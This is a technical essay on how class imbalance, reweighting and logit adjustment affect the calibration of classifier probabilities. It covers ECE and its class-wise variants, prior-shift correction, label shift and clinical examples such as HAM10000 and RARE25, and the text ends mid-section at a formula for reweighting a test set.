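# Calibration error under class imbalance: what class weights and margins do to predicted probabilities

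## Imbalanced classes, predicted probabilities and calibration

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and most neural-network classifiers also assign a probability to each class. These probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the predictions are right. For example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability of melanoma should turn out to be melanoma. Calibration is harder to achieve, and even to define, when some classes are far rarer than others. Practitioners often change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that rare classes count for more. This can raise accuracy on those classes, but it also changes what the predicted probabilities mean. The probability that a spot is melanoma depends partly on how common melanoma is among the spots examined, so a probability that is right for one mix of classes can be wrong for another. Calibration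 therefore has to be judged against a particular mix.

### Long-tailed data and balanced accuracy

HAM10000 is a public collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. *A novel framework of multiclass skin lesion recognition from dermoscopic images* lists 6,705 images of melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles), 1,113 of melanomas and 115 of dermatofibromas, a harmless growth. Researchers call such data long-tailed, meaning that a few head classes have many examples and the tail classes have few. The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, is about 58 here.

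Object recognition datasets have longer tails. ImageNet-LT, a deliberately imbalanced subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, has about 115,800 images in 1,000 categories. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* that its categories range from 5 to 1,280 images, an imbalance ratio of 256.

A model that answers "nevus" for every picture in HAM10000 is right 67% of the time and misses every melanoma. A far more useful model that gets 70% of each class right beats it by three percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly separates the two because the nevi supply two thirds of the cases. Balanced accuracy does separate them. It is the plain average of the accuracies within each class:

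balanced accuracy = (1/K) · Σ_y P(prediction is y, given that the true class is y)

where K is the number of classes. The useful model scores 70% on this measure. The model that always answers "nevus" scores 100% on one class and zero on six, which averages to 14%. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* accordingly lists balanced accuracy among the measures to consult on HAM10000. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, work with its complement, the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes.

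On ImageNet-LT, a model that always predicted the largest class would be right on barely 1% of the images. The usual failure there is doing well on head classes and badly on tail classes. Image researchers check for this with a balanced test set, which has the same number of examples of every class, so ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy. *Margin Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes training on imbalanced data and testing on balanced data as the popular setting in the field.

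### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For each input a network computes one raw score per class, the logit z_y for class y. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies the odds of that class against each of the others by about 2.7.

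Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the training examples. The standard loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the true class y. For the three probabilities above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is.

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true class probabilities. Write q_y for the true probability of class y given the input, and p_y for the probability that the model reports. Two lines are enough for the proof:

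−Σ q_y log p_y = −Σ q_y log q_y + Σ q_y log(q_y / p_y)

Σ q_y log(q_y / p_y) ≥ Σ (q_y − p_y) = 0, with equality only when p = q

The left side of the first line is the expected loss. The first term on the right does not depend on the model's report. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p lies from q, and the second line bounds it from below using the inequality log t ≥ 1 − 1/t. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule strictly proper because only the truthful report minimises the expected loss. They state the theory for rewards to be maximised, so the version for losses has the opposite sign. Right-or-wrong scoring is proper but not strictly proper, because with two classes, a forecaster who believes one class has a 60% probability expects the same score from reporting 60% or 99%.

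The proof leaves two gaps between theory and practice. Its true class probabilities are those of the population that supplied the training data, including that population's class mix. It also concerns an expected value, while a real network is trained on a finite sample. Sarkar (2026) notes in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* that a proper loss does not by itself determine accuracy in finite samples, or calibration when the model is misspecified.

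In a long-tailed sample, the head classes supply most of the examples and therefore most of the gradients that update the network. As a result, according to *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), the network's probabilities, and often its confidence scores, become correlated with the training class mix. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since a rare disease should start from a low probability, but it lowers accuracy on the tail classes.

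Practitioners commonly change the loss in one of two ways to recover that accuracy. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor that depends on its class. In the simplest version, the factor is inversely proportional to class size, so one dermatofibroma in HAM10000 counts as much as 58 nevi. Re-margining adds class-dependent offsets to the logits inside the training loss, so the logit for a rare class must exceed those for the common classes by a wider gap before the loss on a rare-class example becomes small. When the offsets are the logarithms of the class shares, the method is called logit adjustment. Margins are appealing partly because weights can stop having an effect, since, as Menon and colleagues point out, a model with zero loss on every training example remains optimal whatever the weights. Both methods change which predicted probabilities minimize the loss.

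### Calibration and how to measure it

Confidence is the probability that a model gives to the class it predicts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(the prediction is correct, given confidence p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident if its confidence is below its accuracy.

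A model can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. A model that gives every image in HAM10000 the same seven probabilities, the class shares of the collection, always predicts "nevus" with 67% confidence and is right 67% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell one lesion from another. Gneiting and Raftery describe the equivalent in weather forecasting, a forecast that repeats the historical record for the date. Such a forecast is calibrated by construction but often too vague to be of much use. If the HAM10000 model is moved to a balanced test set, its confidence stays at 67% while its accuracy drops to 14%, a gap of 53 points.

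The usual summary statistic is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, |B_m| is the number of predictions in it, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. An example with ten invented predictions and two bins shows the arithmetic.

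| Bin | Confidence of each prediction | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.35 wrong, 0.40 right, 0.40 wrong, 0.45 right | 0.40 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.70 right, 0.80 wrong, 0.85 right, 0.90 right, 0.90 wrong, 0.95 right | 0.85 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.183 = 0.15, or 15%. Without bins, the error would be only 0.07, the difference between the average confidence over all ten predictions (0.67) and the overall accuracy (0.60). It would be smaller because the underconfidence in the lower bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the upper one. Researchers normally use more bins (Zhong and colleagues use 15). ECE also has weaknesses that matter more when classes differ in size.

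A reliability diagram plots the same quantities, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A model is overconfident where its points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. In the example, (0.40, 0.50) is above the diagonal and (0.85, 0.67) is below it. Unlike a single number, the diagram shows where on the confidence scale a model is miscalibrated. It does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, as Guo and colleagues warn, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

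Guo and colleagues used such diagrams to compare two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 equally large classes. The bars of LeNet, an old five-layer network, roughly followed the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The classes were balanced, so imbalance cannot be the only source of overconfidence. Their explanation is that a large network, once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, can still lower its cross-entropy by making its predictions more extreme. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images rose. *VOLTA* (2026) cites work in which Vision Transformers, a newer type of image network, are both accurate and well calibrated, so the finding does not extend to every later design.

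Imbalance worsens calibration, at least on the usual tests. Zhong and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-100 and on a long-tailed version with an imbalance ratio of 100, and the network trained on the long-tailed version was much more overconfident. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that most of the calibration methods it compared did much worse at a ratio of 100 than at 10. Part of such a gap may come from the change in class proportions between long-tailed training data and a balanced test set, as with the model that always answers "nevus".

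### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibration has a second technical meaning, which concerns decisions rather than probabilities. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) studied losses for two classes, +1 and −1, where the sign of a model's score is its decision. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every input on which one class is more probable than the other, any score that minimises the expected loss has the sign of the more probable class. Minimising the loss then leads to the best decisions. They show that a convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there.

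The hinge loss, which underlies the support vector machine, passes this test and still yields no probabilities. For a score s and a true class y it equals max(0, 1 − ys). Let η be the true probability of class +1. For scores between −1 and 1 the expected loss is

η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + s) = 1 + s(1 − 2η)

which is a straight line in s. If η exceeds one half the line slopes downwards, and the best score is s = 1. That holds for η = 0.51 and for η = 0.99 alike, so the ideal output records which class is more probable and nothing about how much more. The exponential loss behaves differently. Its best score is ½ log(η / (1 − η)), from which anyone can work back to η.

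Focal loss, which people do use on imbalanced data, shows the same split. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − p_y)^γ, which shrinks the contribution of examples whose true class the model already gives a high probability. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss is classification-calibrated for every γ ≥ 0 but strictly proper only at γ = 0, where it reduces to cross-entropy. For any larger γ, an ideally trained model is underconfident whenever its top probability lies between 0.5 and 1. With two classes and γ = 2, their formulas imply that when such a model reports 70%, it picks the more likely class, but the true probability of that class is about 91%. Many classification-calibrated losses are not proper, although every strictly proper loss is classification-calibrated.

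Papers on long-tailed data use "calibration" in several senses. Menon and colleagues use "classification calibration" for the requirement that minimising a loss should also minimise the balanced error, but later in the same paper they call a network's probabilities "uncalibrated" in the sense of Guo and colleagues. Wang and colleagues use "margin calibration" in a third sense, for a method that rescales and shifts each example's distance from the decision boundaries, with two trainable numbers per class, to improve decisions on tail classes. They distinguish this from confidence calibration. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) likewise describes an "adaptive calibration function" that pulls predictions towards a more balanced class distribution. A paper can therefore report better calibration in its title without measuring whether predictions given a 70% probability are correct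 70% of the time.

*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) uses "calibrated" to describe predicted probabilities, and it gives a practical reason to care about them even when the goal is accuracy on rare classes. Its method is an ensemble that builds on an existing form of logit adjustment, which subtracts the logarithms of the training class shares from a network's logits. This correction gives unbiased predictions only if the network's original probabilities match the true class probabilities under the training distribution.

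## Which mix of classes the probabilities describe

Subtracting the logarithms of the class shares is a special case of an older rule for converting probabilities that are right for one class mix into probabilities that are right for another. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, motivates the rule with case-control studies, in which researchers recruit, for example, equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A classifier trained on such data learns probabilities for a population in which half the people have the disease. Those probabilities are wrong for an ordinary clinic, even if the training went perfectly.

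### The prior-shift formula

Let π_y be the share of class y in the old mix and π'_y its share in the new one. Bayes' rule gives the true probability of class y for an input x under the old mix:

p_y = π_y · f(x | y) / f(x)

Here f(x | y) measures how common the input is among examples of class y, and f(x) how common it is overall. Suppose the class shares change while the examples within each class stay the same. Then f(x | y) keeps its value, and the true probability under the new mix is

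p'_y = π'_y · f(x | y) / f'(x)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes f(x | y):

p'_y = p_y · (π'_y / π_y) · f(x) / f'(x)

The last factor is the same for every class. Since the new probabilities must sum to one, it follows that

p'_y = p_y · (π'_y / π_y) / Σ_j p_j · (π'_j / π_j)

The correction multiplies each old probability by the ratio of the new class share to the old one, then rescales all of them. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* writes this as adding log(π'_y / π_y) to the logit of class y. If the new mix is balanced, π'_y is the same for every class, so the correction is equivalent to subtracting log π_y from each logit.

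Suppose a model calibrated for the class mix of HAM10000 gives an image a 70% probability of nevus, 25% of melanoma and 5% of dermatofibroma. These classes make up about 67%, 11% and 1.1% of the collection. Dividing each probability by its class's share and rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives 14%, 29% and 57%, so dermatofibroma would be the best guess on a balanced test set.

Saerens and colleagues tested how correcting a classifier's outputs for the true class mix affects accuracy, using a small neural network and an artificial dataset. They trained the network on 500 examples of each of two classes, then varied the first class's share of the test data from 10% to 90%. When the share was 10%, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When it was 50%, as in training, the correction changed nothing, as the formula implies.

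### One patient, two correct probabilities

A model calibrated for a population with 1% prevalence gives a patient a 10% probability of disease, or odds of 1 to 9. In a balanced test set, the overall odds of disease are 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 99, so every patient's odds are 99 times higher. This patient's odds become 11 to 1, and the correct probability is 11/12, or about 92%.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of disease for everyone with a certain sign on a scan, and the sign appears in 11% of sick people and 1% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people at 1% prevalence, 11 sick and 99 healthy people have the sign, so 10% of those with it are sick, as predicted. Among 10,000 people in a balanced test set, 550 sick and 50 healthy people have it, so 92% are sick and the 10% prediction is too low.

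If the sign is all that the model can see, it has one other output, for people without the sign. The correct probability for them is 0.9% at the natural mix and 47% at the balanced one. The ECE of two versions of the model, one calibrated for each mix, then follows from the counts:

| Model | ECE at 1% prevalence | ECE on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 10% and 0.9% | 0% | 49% |
| Reports 92% and 47% | 47% | 0% |

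The two versions contain the same information about each patient, and their logits differ by a constant, log 99, or about 4.6. At 1% prevalence, most of the second version's error is underconfidence. It assigns people without the sign a 53% probability of being healthy, although 99% of them are healthy.

Prati and Johari (2026) prove in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that a calibration measure is unaffected by the class mix exactly when it depends only on how the model's scores are distributed within each class. ECE does not meet that condition, because the accuracy in each bin depends on how many examples each class contributes to the bin.

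The effect also appears in trained networks. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for 30 medical imaging tasks and tested them on data with imbalance ratios from 1 to 10. Class-wise calibration error generally rose as the test mix moved away from the balanced mix of the development test set. Temperature scaling did not solve the problem because it divides all logits by one number, while the correction in the formula adds a different constant to each class's logit. Adding such constants, fitted with weights for the expected mix, kept the error close to zero. All the test sets came from the same collections as the training data, so the examples within each class stayed the same, as the formula assumes. The experiment confirms the formula under that assumption but does not show how often the assumption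 holds between hospitals.

### Natural-mix and balanced testing

Clinical and tabular studies usually test on the natural class mix, for instance by setting aside a random part of the patient records. Plain cross-entropy is the calibrated reference on such a test, because the ideal model under that loss predicts the true class probabilities of the population the data came from. A loss that gives rare classes more influence shifts the ideal model's predictions away from those probabilities, and in clinical experiments, models overestimated risks after rebalancing.

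This reference is accurate only to the extent that the training data match the population. RARE25, a competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's esophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet), used different class mixes for training and testing. According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), the public training set had 2,937 images without cancerous or precancerous changes and 158 with them, or about 19 to 1. The organizers scored the entries at 100 to 1, their estimate of the ratio in routine surveillance. Even a perfect cross-entropy model trained on this set would therefore overestimate the risk. By the formula, an image it rates at 50% should get about 16%.

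One of the eleven teams, IMSY, trained part of its system with class weights and balanced sampling, then used validation data to recalibrate the logits for the 1-to-100 mix. This lets training emphasize the rare class while the final probabilities describe the class mix in the clinic. Only one other team reported a separate calibration step.

Testing at the natural mix also shows how often an alarm would be correct in practice. A detector that flags 90% of diseased images and clears 90% of healthy ones has a balanced accuracy of 90%. On a balanced test set, 90% of its alarms are correct, but with 100 healthy images for every diseased one, about 8% are. Jaspers and colleagues likewise note that balanced accuracy can overstate clinical usefulness, because even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when almost everyone is healthy.

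Image benchmarks usually have the opposite arrangement. In *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective*, Xu, Chai and Yuan describe the standard way to make the long-tailed versions of CIFAR, which is to discard training images so that class sizes fall off exponentially and leave the test set balanced. With an imbalance ratio of 100, a model that used plain cross-entropy and learned the training population perfectly would give the smallest class odds, relative to the largest, that are 100 times too low for the test set.

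Xu and colleagues call this mismatch an inherent bias and derive its size as log π_y + log K, where K is the number of classes. This is the logarithm of the training share divided by the test share, which is the prior-shift correction with its sign reversed. They build it into the training loss so that the network's logits suit the balanced test set without further correction. If such a loss lowers ECE on that test set, part of the gain comes from matching its class mix. The rest may come from less overfitting, and ECE alone does not separate the two.

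Whether rebalancing raises ECE depends on the class mix of the test set. The same loss can raise ECE on a hospital's records but not on a balanced benchmark. Low ECE on a balanced test set is evidence that the probabilities are calibrated for a population in which all classes are equally common. Few users will work with such a population, so most will need to convert the probabilities to their own class mix before using them.

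### Label shift and its limits

The formula assumes that the class shares change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed. Researchers call this label shift; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) also lists the names prior shift and target shift. The usual example is influenza. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) notes that a person with the same symptoms is much more likely to have flu during flu season than outside it.

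Random sampling by class satisfies the assumption automatically. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives over- and undersampling as examples. The formula is therefore well justified when researchers build a balanced test set from the same source as the training data, but the assumption may not hold when a model trained at one hospital is used at another.

Whether to apply the formula also depends on the direction of cause and effect. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that label shift suits problems where the class produces the features, as a disease produces its signs. In other problems the features affect the class, as when a model predicts heart attacks from age and smoking. A clinic with older patients will see more heart attacks, but the risk of a 60-year-old smoker may be the same as elsewhere. If so, the model's probabilities need no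 correction, and applying the formula because heart attacks are more common would make them wrong. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the class probabilities for a given input do not.

#### Diseases that look different in different settings

Patients whom a general practitioner refers to a specialist are more likely to be sick, and their illness may also differ. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models disease as a continuous quantity that counts as illness above a threshold. When prevalence falls in this model, a test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) falls and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) rises. The strength of evidence from a test result can change tenfold, whereas it would not change under label shift.

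*Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests before and after referral. The median prevalence was 19% before referral and 32% after it. On the theory just described, sensitivity should be lower before referral, but it was higher for all seven signs and symptoms. For violent coughing fits as a sign of whooping cough, it was 30 percentage points higher, while for ultrasound in sinusitis it was 22 points lower. Many of these estimates are imprecise, and for six of the seven signs and symptoms the confidence intervals of the two settings overlapped. Still, the differences had no common direction, so no standard adjustment is possible.

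For example, suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity among referred patients. At 32% prevalence, a positive result means a 79% probability of disease. For unreferred patients, at 19% prevalence, the formula gives 65%. But if sensitivity is also 22 percentage points lower in these patients and specificity 7 points lower, as was found for ultrasound, the correct probability is 44%.

One possible fix is to divide a class into subclasses, such as mild and severe disease. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* assumes that each subclass keeps its own distribution and only the subclasses' shares change, so the prior-shift formula applies to the subclasses. The method has to infer the subclasses, and it cannot help with forms of the disease that were absent from training.

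Pure label shift may be uncommon outside experiments. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) assembled eight image tasks with realistic shifts. Class shares changed in four of them, and in all four something else changed too, such as the scanner, the patient population or the location of a wildlife camera. Correcting the class shares would therefore have dealt with only part of the change in each case. They chose the tasks to cover a range of shifts, so the result doesn't estimate how often other changes accompany a change in class shares in general.

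#### Synthetic training examples

Repeating existing images of a rare class changes only the class's share of the training data, while creating new images can also change how images vary within the class. Mixup, a common technique, blends two training images and their labels. Xu and colleagues prove that ordinary mixup preserves the long-tailed class mix if each blend is counted under the class that contributes more to it. Their own variant favours rare classes and produces a mix in which those classes are the majority. Anyone correcting the outputs of a model trained with this variant needs the class mix after blending, because the original dataset's shares no longer describe the training data.

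The probabilities may be wrong even with the right class shares. Another RARE25 team, MEDAI, used a balanced form of mixup, and Jaspers and colleagues report the concern that blended images may miss the subtle variety of early cancers. If so, the model has learned from a cancer class that differs from the real one, and no factor that depends only on class can correct the probabilities.

#### An unknown or drifting mix

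The formula also needs a value for π'. Saerens and colleagues point out that users may have no idea of the true prevalence after a case-control study. The patient with a 10% probability at 1% prevalence should get about 5% if the prevalence is really 0.5%, and 18% if it is 2%. When probabilities are small, an error in the assumed prevalence changes them by nearly the same factor.

Some methods estimate the class mix from unlabelled cases. When the exact prevalence is uncertain, Flores and colleagues suggest evaluating a model over a range of plausible values, which favours models whose probabilities remain useful across that range. If the mix keeps changing, it has to be estimated repeatedly, and *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) addresses this problem.

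Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, give the example of a bank that lets a model route customer messages whenever its confidence is at least 90%. After a service outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten. If the only classes are "complaint" and "other", the odds of a complaint rise sixfold. A message that the model labels "other" with 90% confidence now has a 40% chance of being a complaint, up from 10%, but the model still routes it because its confidence meets the threshold.

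Shifts do not always matter this much. Iqbal and colleagues simulated changes in class shares on five text datasets and found that, for the ready-made decision models they tested, these changes mattered less than the models' existing calibration error. One commercial model had an ECE of 28% on a hate-speech dataset before any shift. The formula leaves probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged and barely changes those very close to 0 or 1, so a moderate shift does little harm when the input nearly determines the class.

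## Measuring calibration error when classes are unequal in size

ECE weights each bin by the number of predictions in it, so errors on rare classes barely affect it. Suppose a model makes 990 perfectly calibrated predictions of a head class and 10 predictions of a tail class, each with 90% confidence. If only four of the ten are right, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.5 on the tail class, but the ECE is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

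A model can also have low ECE without giving useful probabilities. With ten classes of equal size, a model that gives each class a probability of 10% for every image is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. The model that gave every HAM10000 image the class shares as its probabilities also had an ECE of zero.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) construct a case with 450 predictions at 52% confidence, all incorrect, and 550 at 58%, all correct. Both groups fall in the bin from 50% to 60%, where the average confidence is 55.3% and the accuracy is 55%, so the ECE is 0.003. Under imbalance, a tiny error on the head class can cancel a large one on the tail. If all 1,000 predictions in the first example shared a bin, underconfidence of half a percentage point on the head class would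 bring the ECE to zero.

### Class-wise calibration error

One remedy is to compute ECE separately for the predictions of each class and then average over the classes:

class-wise ECE = (1/K) · Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N_k) · |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|

Here N_k is the number of times the model predicts class k, and n_bk is the number of those predictions in bin b. In the first example, the formula gives the average of 0 and 0.5, or 0.25, which is fifty times the ordinary ECE.

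The choice of metric also matters on real data. For an uncorrected network on ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.067, but 0.224 when they treated the classes separately. Histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the accuracy observed in its bin on validation data, reduced ECE by 78% but the class-wise error by only 19%.

This measure still ignores every probability except the highest. A model may regularly give melanoma 5% when the right figure is 15%, and if "nevus" always comes first, no melanoma prediction exists to check. Static calibration error (SCE), which Nixon and colleagues introduced, covers all K probabilities:

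SCE = (1/K) · Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N) · |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|

For each class k, SCE sorts all N examples into bins by the probability the model gives that class. Bin b contains n_bk examples, acc(b,k) is the share of those examples that belong to class k, and conf(b,k) is the average predicted probability of class k in the bin. Because SCE examines each class separately, it detects the melanoma error.

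However, SCE does not give rare classes much more weight. If the first example has only two classes, the ten bad predictions add (10/1000) × 0.5 = 0.005 to the tail class's term and the same to the head class's. SCE averages the two terms to 0.005, the same as ECE, because each term still weights its bins by their share of all examples.

SCE also shrinks as the number of classes grows. For a single example, the absolute errors of the K probabilities sum to at most 2, so SCE cannot exceed 2/K. *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2021) reports an SCE of 0.0082 for a network trained on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. This is 41% of the maximum for 100 classes, 0.02, although it is far smaller than the network's ECE of 0.328. Temperature scaling cut the ECE by 89% but the SCE by only 43%, so ECE alone would make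 the problem seem nearly solved.

Papers also use the name SCE for different quantities. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that a widely used implementation of SCE pools the classes before comparing confidence with accuracy, which lets errors on different classes cancel. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) gives the class-wise formula but describes each bin as holding samples "of the j-th class". If that is read as the true class, accuracy would be 100% in every bin.

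### Adaptive bins and thresholds

Neural networks often give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leaves most equal-width bins nearly empty. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) instead sorts the probabilities for each class and cuts them into R ranges with equally many predictions:

ACE = (1/(K·R)) · Σ_k Σ_r |acc(r,k) − conf(r,k)|

For a rare class, nearly all of those probabilities are tiny. With ten ranges, the ten bad tail predictions from the first example share the top range with 90 others. The gap there is 0.05, and the average over the ten ranges is again 0.005.

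Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) applies the same formula only to probabilities above a cutoff, such as 0.01. If 50 of the tail-class probabilities exceed the cutoff, each of the ten ranges holds five of them. The bad predictions then fill two ranges, and the tail class's error rises to 0.1.

The cutoff can also make TACE miss errors on rare classes. If a model gives everyone a 0.1% risk of a disease that affects 1% of them, all the predicted probabilities for the disease fall below 0.01, so TACE ignores them. Nixon and colleagues themselves note that the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 may matter far more than the difference between 0.300 and 0.301.

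### Bin choice and small samples

With few bins, opposite errors cancel and the measured error is too low. With many bins, chance pushes it up. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in a finite bin rarely equals the confidence exactly, and taking absolute values prevents these random gaps from averaging out. For n predictions with confidence c, the expected gap is about

√(2c(1 − c) / (πn))

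Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy in a bin will differ from its confidence by chance. At 70% confidence, the average gap is about 0.012 for 1,000 predictions and 0.12 for ten. A tail class can therefore look ten times worse calibrated than a head class when both are perfectly calibrated. Balanced test sets reduce this problem but don't remove it. The CIFAR-100 test set has 100 images per class, so with 15 bins, each bin holds fewer than seven predictions per class on average. Some of the class-wise error on ImageNet may also be noise.

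These choices can change which recalibration method ranks first. Nixon and colleagues compared eight methods on CIFAR-10 using 32 variants of calibration error, and six of the eight came first under at least one variant. When they varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, the rankings agreed better with equal-count bins (an average rank correlation of 0.59) than with equal-width bins (0.37). *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also concludes that equal-count bins are more robust. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of methods for correcting trained classifiers, found that binned ECE is also biased towards recalibration methods that themselves use bins, even when those methods make the predictions worse overall.

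### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. With y_ik equal to 1 if example i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, they are

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

log loss = −(1/N) · Σ_i log(probability given to the true class of example i)

Log loss is the average cross-entropy on the test set. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) divides the Brier score by the number of classes, K, so a score of 0.90 on 100 classes in one paper may correspond to 0.009 in another. With two classes, many authors count only the squared error for the positive class, as the examples below do.

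Both scores are proper, but they measure more than calibration. For two classes, Prati and Johari give the standard decomposition of the Brier score, which is exact when all predictions in a bin are equal:

Brier score = π(1 − π) − resolution + reliability

Here π is the share of positives. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the bins spread around π. Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, and it is the only term that concerns calibration.

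At low prevalence, the π(1 − π) term dominates the Brier score. In the earlier example, 11% of sick people and 1% of healthy people have a particular sign on a scan. At 1% prevalence, the calibrated model that uses the sign scores 0.0098, a constant forecast of 1% scores 0.0099, and a constant forecast of 0%, which rules the disease out for everyone, scores 0.0100. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* nevertheless says that low Brier scores mean a model is well calibrated. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns that clinical researchers often misinterpret the score.

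Log loss penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily than the Brier score does. If the true risk is 1% and a model predicts 0.1%, its expected log loss is 25% higher than that of a correct forecast, while its expected Brier score is less than 1% higher. But log loss becomes infinite if an event given a probability of 0% occurs even once, which is why Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score.

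They also point out that either score is good evidence about calibration when comparing a trained model's outputs before and after applying a function to them. The function cannot add information about the classes, so if it lowers the expected score, calibration must have improved. Temperature scaling is such a function, and in the experiment by Islam and colleagues it lowered the Brier score from 0.90 to 0.76. A similar difference between two separately trained networks could come from better calibration, better separation of the classes, or both.

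### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians often summarize calibration with two logistic regressions on the test set. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, write them in terms of L = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the predicted risk p:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + L

logit P(Y = 1) = a' + b · L

The calibration intercept, a, is ideally 0. A negative value means the predicted risks are too high on average. The calibration slope, b, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

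The calibration intercept and slope suit class imbalance well because changing the class mix adds a constant to the log-odds. When the scan-sign model calibrated for a balanced population is used at 1% prevalence, its intercept is −4.6 and its slope is 1. ECE would be large but would not show that one constant could fix the error. In a real example, van den Goorbergh and colleagues balanced training data on ovarian tumours, 19% of which were malignant. On test data with the original mix, their models' intercepts were between −1.32 and −1.50. The prior-shift formula predicts −1.44.

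The regressions estimate an intercept and a slope from all the cases at once, so they need fewer rare events than bins do. But they can miss errors. A model that overestimates medium risks and underestimates low and high ones may have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues therefore also plot a smooth calibration curve. With more than two classes, the regressions have to treat each class in turn as the positive one.

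### Reweighting the test set

A test set with one class mix can yield the ECE for another. Let π_y be the share of class y in the test set and π*_y its share in the population of interest. Each example i gets a weight that depends on its true class:

w_i = π*_y / π_y, where y is the true class of example i

The weights then replace the counts throughout the ECE formula:

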